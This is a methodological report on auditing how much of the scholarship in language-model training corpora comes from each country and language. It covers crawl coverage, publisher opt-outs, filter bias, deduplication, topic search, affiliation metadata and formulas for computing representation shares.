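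*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), from the Data Science for Social Impact research group at the University of Pretoria, reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl are in an African language. A model trained on the crawl can therefore learn little from theses, teaching materials or anything else written in Hausa or Setswana. The figure doesn't measure how much African scholarship the crawl contains, because researchers in Africa publish mostly in English, French, Arabic and Portuguese.

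Some of the shortage comes from labelling. Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 28 of the more than 2,000 African languages, and a developer who selects pages by label will miss a Hausa page that the detector has marked as Arabic. Data Science for Social Impact also describes a campaign in which 85 volunteers in 19 countries gave Common Crawl 700 web addresses to start from. The group credits the campaign with adding 343,000 pages in African languages to a crawl in late 2025, and the number of pages in Setswana nearly quadrupled. Pages can evidently get into the crawl through suggested addresses as well as links, but a journal's editors would have to know that they can make suggestions.

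### Publishers' opt-outs

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away or not to save certain pages. Common Crawl obeys these files, and The New York Times and a growing number of other rights holders have used them to block it, largely to keep their text out of AI training. Owners can also forbid crawling in their terms of service, which crawlers can't easily read. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4 and that websites had fully blocked crawlers from about 5% of it, with the best-maintained sources affected most. The two groups of pages may overlap.

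In the European Union, companies may copy text for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way, but research organisations may copy it for scientific research despite an opt-out. Developers who reuse other people's datasets rely on the compilers to have respected the opt-outs. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) say in *TildeOpen LLM* that they relied on compilers in this way for the web text in their model, which the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages.

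An opt-out affects only later crawls, so a publisher that blocks crawlers today may be well represented in old corpora such as C4 and missing from new ones. The opt-out also covers only the publisher's own site. If the author has put a copy on a university website, a crawler can still save that copy, and an auditor who counts domains will see the publisher's share fall and the university's rise even though the scholarship is the same. When some site owners block crawlers, those who stay open make up a larger share of the corpus, so opt-outs can raise the share of state media.

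### Filters for harmful text

Developers remove pages they consider toxic or obscene. Some still use the word list behind C4, which discarded many harmless pages along with the pornography. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tools treat some groups of people differently. They tested four pretraining filters: the C4 word list, a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Dolma corpus, and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check text while someone uses a chatbot.

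The team started from 102,727 English documents in a Common Crawl snapshot from 2024. They identified sentences that mentioned a gender or a nationality, or named a person whose gender and country of birth they could look up, and recorded which tools flagged each sentence. These are some of the results for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged:

| Who the sentence mentions | C4 word list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard (Meta) | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) |
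|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| East Asians | 82.2% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |

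The C4 word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged. This rate leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so it isn't the share of all sentences about Central Americans that the list removes. Filters may rarely flag such sentences, and the ones they do flag may come mostly from sexual advertising. The three guardrails' high rates for the same sentences fit that explanation, but the audit doesn't test it.

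The filters also give different results. Stranisci and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. The slur list flagged 15.1% of the sentences about Western Europeans and 0.2% of those about Central Americans, and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people. The C4 word list shows the clearest pattern, which a developer could avoid by choosing a different filter.

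Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The team had chosen many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. In one example relevant to research, the Dolma classifier flagged a plain description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

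All of this concerns the people a text mentions. A filter of this kind can't detect who wrote the text, so it applies the same word list whether a German or a Salvadoran anthropologist is describing the same sexual violence in El Salvador. But scholars often study their own countries, so a filter that removes more text about a region is likely to remove more text by its scholars. The audit can't show how large this effect is for Brazil or Nigeria, because no South American or African region had the 50 sentences the team required.

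### TildeOpen's removal of Russian text

Developers sometimes exclude a viewpoint on purpose. Bergmanis and colleagues did so in two steps when preparing data for TildeOpen. In every language, they removed websites on public and custom blacklists, including Russian state media sanctioned by the European Union. They then used a statistical method to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they shared, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

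The case for the blacklists is strong. Bergmanis and colleagues regard compliance with the sanctions as a legal obligation. They also cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers. In an audit of ten chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated false claims from the network. A developer who counted each of those articles as a separate view would let the network's operators decide the balance of views in the corpus.

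They argue that Russian law causes deletion by subject by making much of the debate impossible. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring a prison sentence of up to 15 years, and a law from December 2022 bans most favourable discussion of LGBT people. The Russian text that remains online therefore makes Russians appear to agree with their government more than they do, while people writing in the model's other languages can still disagree in public.

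That argument works best for recent writing about the war and about LGBT people. It is much weaker for history, because much Russian historical writing predates those laws and scholars in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Israel also write in Russian. Deleting by subject removes the work of exiles and dissidents along with the state broadcaster's. An archival study of Soviet collectivisation could easily fall into a cluster with "history" among its keywords. If such studies were deleted, the model would learn about Soviet farming mostly from writing in other languages.

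Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that filtering TildeOpen's training data may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They could not afford to train a second model without the filter, and they did not test the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter made its answers more accurate. Because they described what they removed and why, an auditor who finds little Russian work on history in the data can trace the gap to the filter. This is rarely possible with a commercial model.

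### Repeated texts and how often a model reads them

Deduplication can favour large languages when developers lack the computing power to apply it evenly. Bergmanis and colleagues used a program that marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and marks a document as a duplicate when more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. For most languages they ran it on all the text at once. For French and German they ran it on each source separately, and for English they relied on the deduplication that each dataset's compilers had already done. If an article appeared in two datasets, usually only one copy would remain if it was in Latvian, but both could remain if it was in English.

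Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates only if they share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Changing one word can alter 20 of those sequences, so a preprint and the revised journal article will often both stay in the corpus. Papers from fields where researchers post preprints, such as physics and economics, may then appear twice, while those by historians who publish only the final version appear once.

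Repeating text can help smaller languages. Bergmanis and colleagues trained on the text of their smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, which reduced the ratio of English to Latvian text from 41:1 to 17:1. They also ordered the training data so that the model would see roughly equal amounts of each language at the start and during the last quarter of training, and more English and other large languages in between.

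Like the Olmo 3 team, Kandpal and colleagues chose their weights by test results, but they trained a small model on each of the larger sources instead of on different mixtures. They gave more weight to the sources whose models did well on questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. They aimed to use no source more than six times in a training run of one trillion tokens, but used some up to 16 times in a run twice as long. Two of the tests, ARC and MMLU, contain what Bergmanis and colleagues call America-centric topics. Weights chosen this way may favour sources that help a model pass American exams, regardless of how useful those sources are for understanding Brazil.

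Sampling weights can change an audit's result more than any of the filters. Suppose a corpus contains 90 million tokens of English scholarship on Brazilian land reform and 10 million tokens in Portuguese. If the developer trains on the English text six times and the Portuguese text once, the Portuguese share of the training text on this topic is 10 / (6 × 90 + 10), or 1.8%, instead of 10%. Training on the Portuguese text 2.5 times and the English text once would raise the share to 22%.

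## Finding the texts on a topic and assigning their origin

Corpora don't come with lists of their documents on a given topic, such as Brazilian land reform, so auditors have to search for them and then decide where each one came from. Both steps produce errors. Errors that affect all countries and languages equally do little harm to a comparison, but search tools and databases usually work better for some countries and languages than for others.

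### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a search works:

precision = (retrieved documents that are on the topic) / (all retrieved documents)

recall = (retrieved documents that are on the topic) / (all documents in the corpus that are on the topic)

To estimate precision, an auditor reads a random sample of the retrieved documents. If 170 out of 200 concern Brazilian land reform, precision is about 85%, give or take 5 percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed documents are scattered among billions of others, and a random sample of the whole corpus would probably contain none of them. An auditor can instead compile a list of known works, for example from the bibliographies of Brazilian and foreign textbooks, find out which of them are in the corpus, and count how many of those the search retrieved. The list has to come from a source other than the search,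 or the recall estimate will be too high.

Another solution is to sample documents that the search rejected but that might be relevant. Suppose a search retrieves 2,000 documents with 85% precision, so 1,700 are on the topic. The auditor gathers 50,000 other documents that mention both Brazil and land, reads 500 at random and finds 5 that the search should have retrieved. That implies about 500 missed documents and a recall of 1,700 / 2,200, or 77%. Because this estimate rests on only 5 documents, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 91%. Relevant documents outside the 50,000 would lower recall further.

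### How English keywords bias a slice

The simplest search uses a list of words and phrases. An English list for this topic might include "land reform", "agrarian reform" and "landless workers", and it would match a Portuguese article only if the article had an English title or abstract. Suppose a corpus has 600 English and 400 Portuguese documents on the topic, and the list matches 90% of the English ones and 30% of the Portuguese ones. The slice will have 540 English and 120 Portuguese documents, so the Portuguese share falls from 40% to 18%. A precision check would not reveal this, since every document in the slice could be relevant.

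An auditor who has estimated precision and recall separately for each language can correct the totals:

estimated documents on the topic = retrieved documents × precision / recall

For Portuguese, that gives 120 × 1 / 0.3 = 400. But the formula can't be used to find out who wrote the 280 missing documents. Articles with English abstracts probably come more often from internationally indexed journals, so the 120 the search found may not be representative of the rest. It is better to search in Portuguese from the start.

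Translating the English list of search terms isn't enough to find work in other languages. Brazilian scholars write about *latifúndios* (very large estates), *assentamentos* (settlements for landless families) and *grilagem* (taking land with forged titles), and none of these terms is a translation of "land reform". An author writing for Brazilian readers may name the state of Pará without mentioning Brazil. The Spanish *reforma agraria* differs from the Portuguese *reforma agrária* only by an accent, so a search that ignores accents will also return work on Peru and Mexico. People who know each literature should write the list for it.

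Limiting a search to one language can also change which countries appear. In *Wikiwhere*, Körner, Sennikova and colleagues (2016) compared the sources linked in the English and German Wikipedia articles on Russia's annexation of Crimea. The German article favoured Russian over Ukrainian sources more strongly than the English one, even though many of the linked pages were in English and the German article's editors could easily have used more of the same pages.

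Keywords also retrieve irrelevant text when they have more than one meaning. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the 21.3 million full-text papers that S2ORC now contains to find which language models scientists use in their research. One of the models is called SOLAR, but in most papers "solar" refers to the sun. A dictionary of model names found matches in 339,787 papers, and checking whether ambiguous names referred to models reduced this by 35%, to 220,844.

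No one could have checked so many papers by hand. Dunivin had a language model label 1,500 passages containing ambiguous names, after testing it on passages that people had labelled, and then trained a smaller classifier on those labels. During training the name itself was hidden, so the classifier had to learn from the surrounding words. Its F1 score was 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

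F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This score applies only to names that the dictionary had found. If a paper used a model that was missing from the dictionary, the classifier never received its name. Similarly, if an audit of land reform ran its classifier only on documents that the keywords had retrieved, the classifier's score would not reflect the relevant documents that the keywords missed.

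### Phrase indexes, embeddings and classifiers

An exact-phrase index finds every occurrence of a given sequence of words in a corpus. Elazar and colleagues built one for their study of ten corpora, and a newer tool called infini-gram can search trillions of tokens for phrases of any length. An auditor can use such an index to check whether a corpus contains a particular work. The search phrase should be a distinctive sentence from the middle of the text, because a title may match an entry in someone else's bibliography. The search can still fail if a scanning error has changed one letter in that sentence.

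The index also has to cover the corpus being audited. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an infini-gram index of public text as a stand-in for pretraining data in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They caution that a match in the index is not evidence that any particular model trained on the passage.

Embedding search looks for similar meaning instead of identical words. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

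similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

An auditor can embed a description of the topic and retrieve the documents most similar to it. With a multilingual embedding model, an English description can retrieve Portuguese articles that share no words with it. But recall may vary by language, because these models handle some languages better than others. Many pipelines also embed only the beginning of a long document, so they could miss a history of Brazilian agriculture that doesn't reach land reform until its fifth chapter.

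A classifier trained on documents that people have labelled relevant or irrelevant gives each new document a probability of being relevant. Raising the probability required for inclusion usually improves precision and lowers recall. A sensible procedure is to gather candidates with multilingual keywords and embeddings, then use a classifier to remove the irrelevant ones. The labelled examples have to include every language in the audit, and the auditor should measure precision and recall for each language.

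All of this assumes that people can agree on what is relevant. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) had two annotators assign 100 clusters of web documents to 14 categories of culture. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators settled on a shared answer for 85 clusters, and labels based on embeddings matched it in 18.8% of cases. Adding a language model to review the labels raised this to 22.4%. Categories such as "concepts" and "knowledge" are much vaguer than land reform, but readers could still disagree about a study of soya exports with one chapter on who owns the land. An auditor therefore needs a written rule for such cases and at least two people to apply it.

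Searching a sample of a corpus saves time but can show gaps that the full corpus doesn't have. Al Ghussin and colleagues first used a sample that kept only about a fiftieth of the English text. It seemed to contain too little text from the Caribbean in any of the 14 categories, but the gaps disappeared in the full corpus. An auditor who samples languages at different rates has to scale the counts back up before comparing them.

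### Separating scholarship from text about it

A search for land reform will return news reports, encyclopedia entries and activists' websites as well as scholarship. An auditor of scholarship has to remove these other texts or put them in a separate slice. Collections such as S2ORC consist almost entirely of papers, but web text mixes genres. A Brazilian university, for example, may have journals, press releases and course notes on the same domain.

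No single feature reliably identifies a text as scholarship. A reference list rules out most news reports, but Wikipedia articles have references too. An abstract, a DOI and named authors with affiliations are better evidence when they occur together, although many older articles have none of them. A classifier can help if it is trained to distinguish articles in known journals from text on news sites and in encyclopedias. It needs examples of both kinds in every language. If all the Portuguese examples were news, it could learn to treat Portuguese as a sign that a text isn't scholarship.

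Summaries of research belong in the separate slice because they have a different origin from the work they describe. A Wikipedia article on the Land Statute of 1964 might cite ten Brazilian historians, but Wikipedia's editors chose them. Counting the article as scholarship would mix the editors' choices with those of the corpus developers.

### What the country of a web page means

Once the slice is ready, each document needs an origin label. For a web page, "country" can mean several things, and they often conflict:

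| Meaning of "country" | Evidence for it | Common source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Where the author works | Affiliation printed in the text | Many pages don't give one |
| Where the server is | IP address | Sites rent servers abroad |
| Which country's domain the site uses | Ending of the address, such as .br | .com and .org belong to no country |
| Which readers the page is for | Country code that the page declares, such as pt-BR | Software may fill it in automatically |

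A source audit usually needs the author's workplace, and the other three are only substitutes for it. Place names in the text cannot serve as a substitute. *Dataset Maps*, which measures how well language datasets represent different countries, identifies the countries that each dataset mentions. That method would classify a book on Pernambuco by a historian in Chicago as Brazilian.

The server audits of C4 and other corpora relied on IP addresses, the numbers that computers use to find each other on the internet. Körner and colleagues tested how often this method gives the right country for sources that Wikipedia links to. They compared the results with DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia that often records where a website's owner is based. They checked 255 of DBpedia's locations by hand and found that 95% were correct.

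On about 234,000 links, the IP address alone gave the right country 61% of the time. A model that combined it with the domain ending and the page's language was right 81% of the time. When the three kinds of evidence all pointed to different countries, the IP address was right in 30% of cases and the model in 77%. Across all links from the English Wikipedia, the IP address was right only 30% of the time. Wikiwhere dates from 2016, and its accuracy figures are for locating a website's owner, not an article's author. For example, a Brazilian economist's article may appear on a site owned by a publisher in Amsterdam, so correctly locating the owner would not locate the author.

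**Country domains.** *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) used domain endings to sort 147 billion Common Crawl pages by country, producing a corpus of 423 billion words from 158 countries. A page under .ca counted as Canadian. Dunn dropped endings without a country, such as .com, and country endings that companies everywhere use for other reasons, such as .ai and .tv. Dunn assumed only that someone in Canada produced the text on a .ca page, and that person could be a Brazilian on a one-year fellowship.

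Countries differ in how much they use their own domain endings. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, expect the method to over-represent Estonia, where the national ending is popular, and under-represent the United States, where it isn't. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) likewise notes that .us covers a smaller part of the American web than .nz does of New Zealand's. An auditor of scholarship also needs a rule for .edu, which isn't tied to a country but is used almost entirely by American institutions.

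The results also depend heavily on processing. In an earlier version of Dunn's corpus, 1.42% of the words came from North America and 1.31% from Brazil. In the later version, which used more crawls and different cleaning rules, North America had 12.15% and Brazil 0.53%. Western Europe's share rose from 14.6% to 33.6%, although it has 5.7% of the world's population. Dunn and Adams found a correlation of 0.39 between a country's population and the amount of text attributed to it in the earlier version. Part of this mismatch must be real, since people in some countries write much more for the web than people in others, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many labels are wrong.

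### FineWeb-CLaR

Al Ghussin and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to label FineWeb and FineWeb-2, which together have 30.9 billion documents in English and many other languages. For a sample of Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026, they first compared each page's domain ending with the language codes that the page and its server declared. Each record counted as a weighted vote for a country. The vote had a weight of 3 if the ending and both codes agreed, and 2 if no code supported or contradicted the ending. They added up the votes for each website, subdomain and top-level folder to produce a lookup table with 1,335,000 entries. A high-confidence entry needed votes with a total weight of at least 20, a share of at least 90% for one country, and records from at least three crawls.

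Their program labels a document by checking first for an explicit country setting in the web address, then for a match in the table, then for a hint such as "/jp/", and finally the domain ending. It does not use the document's text. At the last step it ignores endings that many foreign sites use, including Colombia's .co. A Colombian university whose address ends in .edu.co therefore gets a label only if other evidence points to Colombia.

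This procedure gave a country to 25.61% of the documents. The lookup table supplied labels for 15% of all documents and domain endings alone for 9.5%, and only 7.7% of documents had a high-confidence label. The other 74.39% had no label at all. To test the labels, the team took 1,000 addresses at each confidence level and compared the assigned country with the server's location and with the country that the page itself declared:

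| Confidence in the label | All three agree | All three differ | Label matches page's declared country | Label matches server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9.1% | 14.4% | 41.4% | 21.9% |
| Medium | 3.6% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Low | 3.8% | 22.6% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| No table entry (hint or domain ending only) | 9.3% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 37.8% |

Even among high-confidence addresses, all three countries matched only 9.1% of the time. The three signals measure different things and nobody knows the true answer, so this doesn't mean that 90.9% of the labels are wrong. Al Ghussin and colleagues present the comparison as a test of agreement and say that the labels do not show where authors are. The declared country comes partly from the same language codes that helped to build the lookup table, so it isn't a fully independent check. This overlap may explain some of the better agreement at high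 confidence.

A country's total can also depend on a single website. The team studied 5,954 combinations of language and country that had enough text, such as Arabic from Egypt. In 34% of them, more than half of the documents came from one domain. In 83 combinations, all of the documents came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages. An auditor should therefore list the domains behind a large count for a small country before drawing conclusions from it.

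### From a DOI to an author's institution

For scholarly works, bibliographic databases offer more direct evidence of where authors work. The usual method is to look up a paper's DOI in OpenAlex, which lists its authors' institutions. OpenAlex gets affiliations mainly from Crossref, where most scholarly publishers register DOIs, and from PubMed, the American index of medical research. If neither has them, it collects them from publishers' web pages. Software then matches text such as "Depto. de História, USP" to an entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of institutions, and the paper takes that entry's country.

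Dunivin followed this route for papers that use language models, after putting all the DOIs in the same format. OpenAlex had records for 117,324 of 127,643 papers (91.9%), and nearly all of those records listed authors. But only 30,115 had an institution that OpenAlex had identified, and 30,091 had one with a country, so fewer than a quarter of all the papers got a country label.

Dunivin recovered many of the missing countries from OpenAlex's author profiles, which list the institutions where a person has worked and in which years. An institution counted only if the profile placed the author there in the year the paper was published. Among papers that used a single family of models, this raised the proportion with a country for the first or last author from 42.6% to 77.1%. For papers that used Qwen, a Chinese family, it rose from 12.4% to only 49.6%. Researchers in China use Chinese models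 more than others do, so the papers still without a country were probably Chinese more often than the rest, and leaving them out would probably understate China's share.

Some of these gaps came from recent problems with OpenAlex. After OpenAlex released a new version in November 2025, Jahn (2025) reported in *Decrease in affiliation metadata* that only about 6% of the articles Elsevier had published that year had affiliations. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) examined 13 million articles and concluded that publishers had probably not sent Crossref enough information, although the version change had also caused technical errors.

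OpenAlex has since improved its matching. ROR's *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search* (2026) reports that the method OpenAlex adopted has higher precision and recall than the old one. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, report a marked improvement after an update in August and September 2026, by which time Dunivin had collected the papers. They counted the publications of 200 German institutions in 630 leading journals and found 6.8% fewer links between papers and institutions in OpenAlex than in Scopus.

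They then examined 4,645 links that only Scopus had, taken from cases where the two databases differed widely. Only two were cases where OpenAlex had the institution's name but failed to match it. In 23%, OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any of the paper's authors, and in another 34% it had dropped or replaced the affiliation of the author in question, so better matching software can't fix these cases.

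German institutions in leading journals are close to a best case, and Lovakov and Sterligov expect worse results for less established journals and for developing countries. Even in their sample, 19 journals, almost all in the social sciences and humanities, typically had fewer than half of their papers linked to any institution in OpenAlex. By contrast, among two million recent biomedical papers from PubMed Central, *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) found no institution for only 2.8% of first authors. Older work is also harder to place. In *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), 60% to 64% of the OpenAlex records for each year from 2000 to 2005 had no country. A slice on land reform includes many history articles from before 2005, so most of its papers could lack an origin label.

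Works without a DOI drop out even earlier. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that OpenAlex has DOIs for relatively few of the Chinese journal articles it lists, so a search by DOI would miss many of them. An auditor can match articles without a DOI by title, year and author surname, but has to check a sample by hand because different articles can have the same title.

Even when OpenAlex lists an institution, it may be the wrong one. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes a test on the École des Ponts, a French engineering school. OpenAlex retrieved 93% of the school's known publications, but 24% of the documents it returned belonged to other institutions. Commercial databases make mistakes too. Lovakov and Sterligov found a physicist at the University of Antwerp whom OpenAlex assigned to an institute in Minsk. Scopus listed Antwerp but added a German laboratory that the published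 article doesn't mention.

There are two ways to fill some of the remaining gaps. One is to use the country that OpenAlex estimates from the affiliation text when it can't identify the institution. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) used these estimates because they cover more papers. The other is to read affiliations from the articles. COMET (2026), a project to improve research metadata, trained a small language model to do this and applied it to every paper on arXiv up to December 2025. An auditor could do the same with a corpus if the developer's cleaning has left the first page intact.

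### Language labels, translations and scholars abroad

Software can help determine a text's linguistic origin by detecting its language, but it makes many errors on web text. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages that native speakers had labelled. Most had average F1 scores in the 60s, out of 100, on the languages they were designed to recognise. One detector, GlotLID, scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text.

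These averages give a small language as much weight as a large one, so they understate how well detectors handle Portuguese. But they may overstate the detectors' overall accuracy, because the team used existing language labels to choose pages for people to check and so missed pages that no detector recognised. When detectors get a language wrong, they mostly mistake it for a larger one, according to *ConLID* (2025). A community's own account of a land dispute, written in a small Indigenous language, could therefore be counted as Spanish or Portuguese.

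For journal articles, pages that mix languages are probably a bigger problem. A Portuguese article may have an English abstract and appear on a site with English menus. If the crawler saved only the abstract page, a language detector will correctly label it English. Detecting the language of each paragraph separately would reveal the mixture.

Translations need two labels, one for the language of the text in the corpus and one for the language in which the work first appeared. An auditor may be able to identify the original language from a translator's name on the title page, a note giving the original title or a library catalogue. Some Brazilian journals publish the same article in Portuguese and English, and an auditor should record these as two texts of one work. Machine translations rarely credit a translator, so the auditor may have to search for the original.

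Affiliations also can't identify scholars who work outside their own country. Dunivin tried to use names to find researchers with links to China. A program that recognises Chinese names identified 11.5% of papers in the main analysis as having a first or last author with such a name but no recorded Chinese institution. Its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.91, but the reference labels came from other automatic rules, so these figures measure agreement between methods. Dunivin says the program cannot identify anyone's nationality. The approach would work worse for Brazil, because people in Portugal, Angola and Mozambique have many of the same names.

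Where someone trained or first published is better evidence of a link to a country than where they work now, and author profiles or published CVs sometimes record it. An auditor could give a Brazilian historian in Paris two labels, France for the current workplace and Brazil for earlier ones, and report the results both ways. Neither label shows whether the historian's views are closer to those of colleagues in São Paulo or in Paris.

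## Counting sources and comparing them with a baseline

After searching and labelling, an auditor has a list of documents on a topic, some of them labelled by country. The auditor must decide what to count before calculating India's share of the scholarship. Judging whether that share is too small also requires choosing a baseline from outside the corpus. These choices can change the answer by a factor of two or more, even if every label is correct.

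### The share formula

Because training gives more weight to long and repeated texts, an origin's share of the training text is

share of origin o = [sum over documents of t × n × a(o)] / [the same sum, added up over all origins]

For each document, t is the number of tokens left after filtering, n is the number of times the model trains on it, and a(o) is the fraction of its authorship from origin o. If the developer left a document out of the training mix, its n is 0. Setting t and n to 1 for every document gives the document share, which counts a book and an abstract equally. If a developer hasn't published its mixture weights, an auditor can only set n to 1, and the result describes the pool of text rather than what the model trained on.

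Scholarship on the Bengal famine of 1943 is a useful example. The famine killed around three million people in a province of British India that is now divided between India and Bangladesh. Scholars disagree about how much a poor rice harvest, wartime inflation and British government decisions contributed to it. All the numbers that follow are invented. A search finds 1,600 documents, and for 400 of them the auditor can establish where the authors work. The initial assumptions are that each of the 400 has authors in only one country and that the model trains on each document once.

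| Where the authors work | Documents | Mean tokens kept | Total tokens | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 120 | 12,000 | 1,440,000 | 30% | 42.6% |
| United States | 140 | 10,000 | 1,400,000 | 35% | 41.4% |
| India | 100 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Bangladesh | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 5% | 1.2% |
| Elsewhere | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% | 3.0% |
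| All | 400 | 8,450 | 3,380,000 | 100% | 100% |

India has 25% of the documents but only 11.8% of the tokens, because many of the Indian documents are just abstracts. If a full article has 12,000 tokens and an abstract has 300, about 32 of the 100 Indian documents are full articles. If the developer trained twice on the British and American texts because a quality classifier scored them higher, India's share of the training tokens would fall to 6.4%.

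The labels are based on where an author worked, so the 1981 book on famines by Amartya Sen, an Indian economist then at Oxford, would count as British.

### The representation ratio and concentration

The representation ratio compares the corpus with a baseline:

representation ratio = origin's share of the topic slice / origin's share of the baseline

A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and 0.5 means the origin's share is half its share of the baseline. Suppose scholars in India wrote 40% of all published work on the famine, and full texts have the same average length everywhere, so India's share of the baseline is 40% whether measured by documents or by tokens. India's ratio is then 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63 by documents and 0.118 / 0.40 = 0.30 by tokens.

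The two ratios differ because Indian documents in this corpus are shorter, with an average of 4,000 tokens compared with 8,450 for documents in general. That is a factor of 0.47, and 0.63 × 0.47 = 0.30. The factor of 0.63 comes from Indian works that are missing, and the factor of 0.47 from works that are present only in part. A developer could fill in the partial works by finding the full texts of articles it already has as abstracts, but adding the missing works would require new sources.

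Auditors decide by convention how low a ratio must be to count as a problem. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel and colleagues (2023) compared the probability that language models give to each country with that country's share of English speakers. They listed countries whose probability was too low by at least a chosen factor, set at 3 for extreme cases. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), a study of the countries in image captions, uses 1.5 to catch smaller differences. India's share in the famine example is too low by a factor of 1.6 in documents and 3.4 in tokens. With a threshold of 3, an auditor would report a problem only when counting tokens.

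A ratio describes one origin at a time. The Gini coefficient, which Longpre and colleagues used for the countries that produce datasets, summarises how unevenly all the origins contribute. With the amounts from n origins sorted from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, it is

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1) / n

For the five rows of the famine table, G is 0.34 by documents and 0.49 by tokens. G depends on which origins are listed. Adding five countries with no documents would raise the first figure to 0.67, so an auditor should settle the list before counting. G also measures distance from equal shares, not from a baseline, so it would stay the same if India and the United Kingdom swapped counts.

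Another simple measure is the share of work about a place that comes from that place. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *AtlasNLP* for language datasets described in computational linguistics papers. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data, fewer than half of the datasets about the country had a domestic institution among their producers. In the famine example, scholars in India and Bangladesh wrote 30% of the documents and 13% of the tokens. This measure doesn't require a baseline, but it can't distinguish a gap in the corpus from a gap in the published literature.

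### Works with authors in several countries

When authors from different countries write an article together, the auditor has to decide how to credit each country. Full counting gives each country one whole article. Fractional counting divides one article among them, so an article with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France gives those countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, as *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) explains. Both methods give the same result for single-author articles, which are common in the discipline of history.

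*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reviews the many variants. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, show how much they can differ for one article with five authors. Two work in country 1, two work in country 2, and the fifth has one post in country 2 and another in country 3.

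| How the article's credit is divided | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equally among countries | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equally among organisations | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Equally among listed addresses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Equally among authors | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| First author only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Corresponding author only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

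Waltman and van Eck generally recommend dividing credit among authors or addresses. If nine of an article's ten authors work at one organisation and one at another, giving each organisation half the credit probably overstates the second's contribution. Crediting only the first author makes little sense in fields that list authors alphabetically, as economists often do. When dividing by author, Waltman and van Eck split the credit of someone with posts in two countries equally between them, although that person may have done all the work in one place.

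Full counting and fractional counting suit different purposes. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) mentions the argument that full counting measures participation, while fractional counting measures contribution. It also notes the common criticism that, under full counting, countries' totals add up to more than the number of publications in the world.

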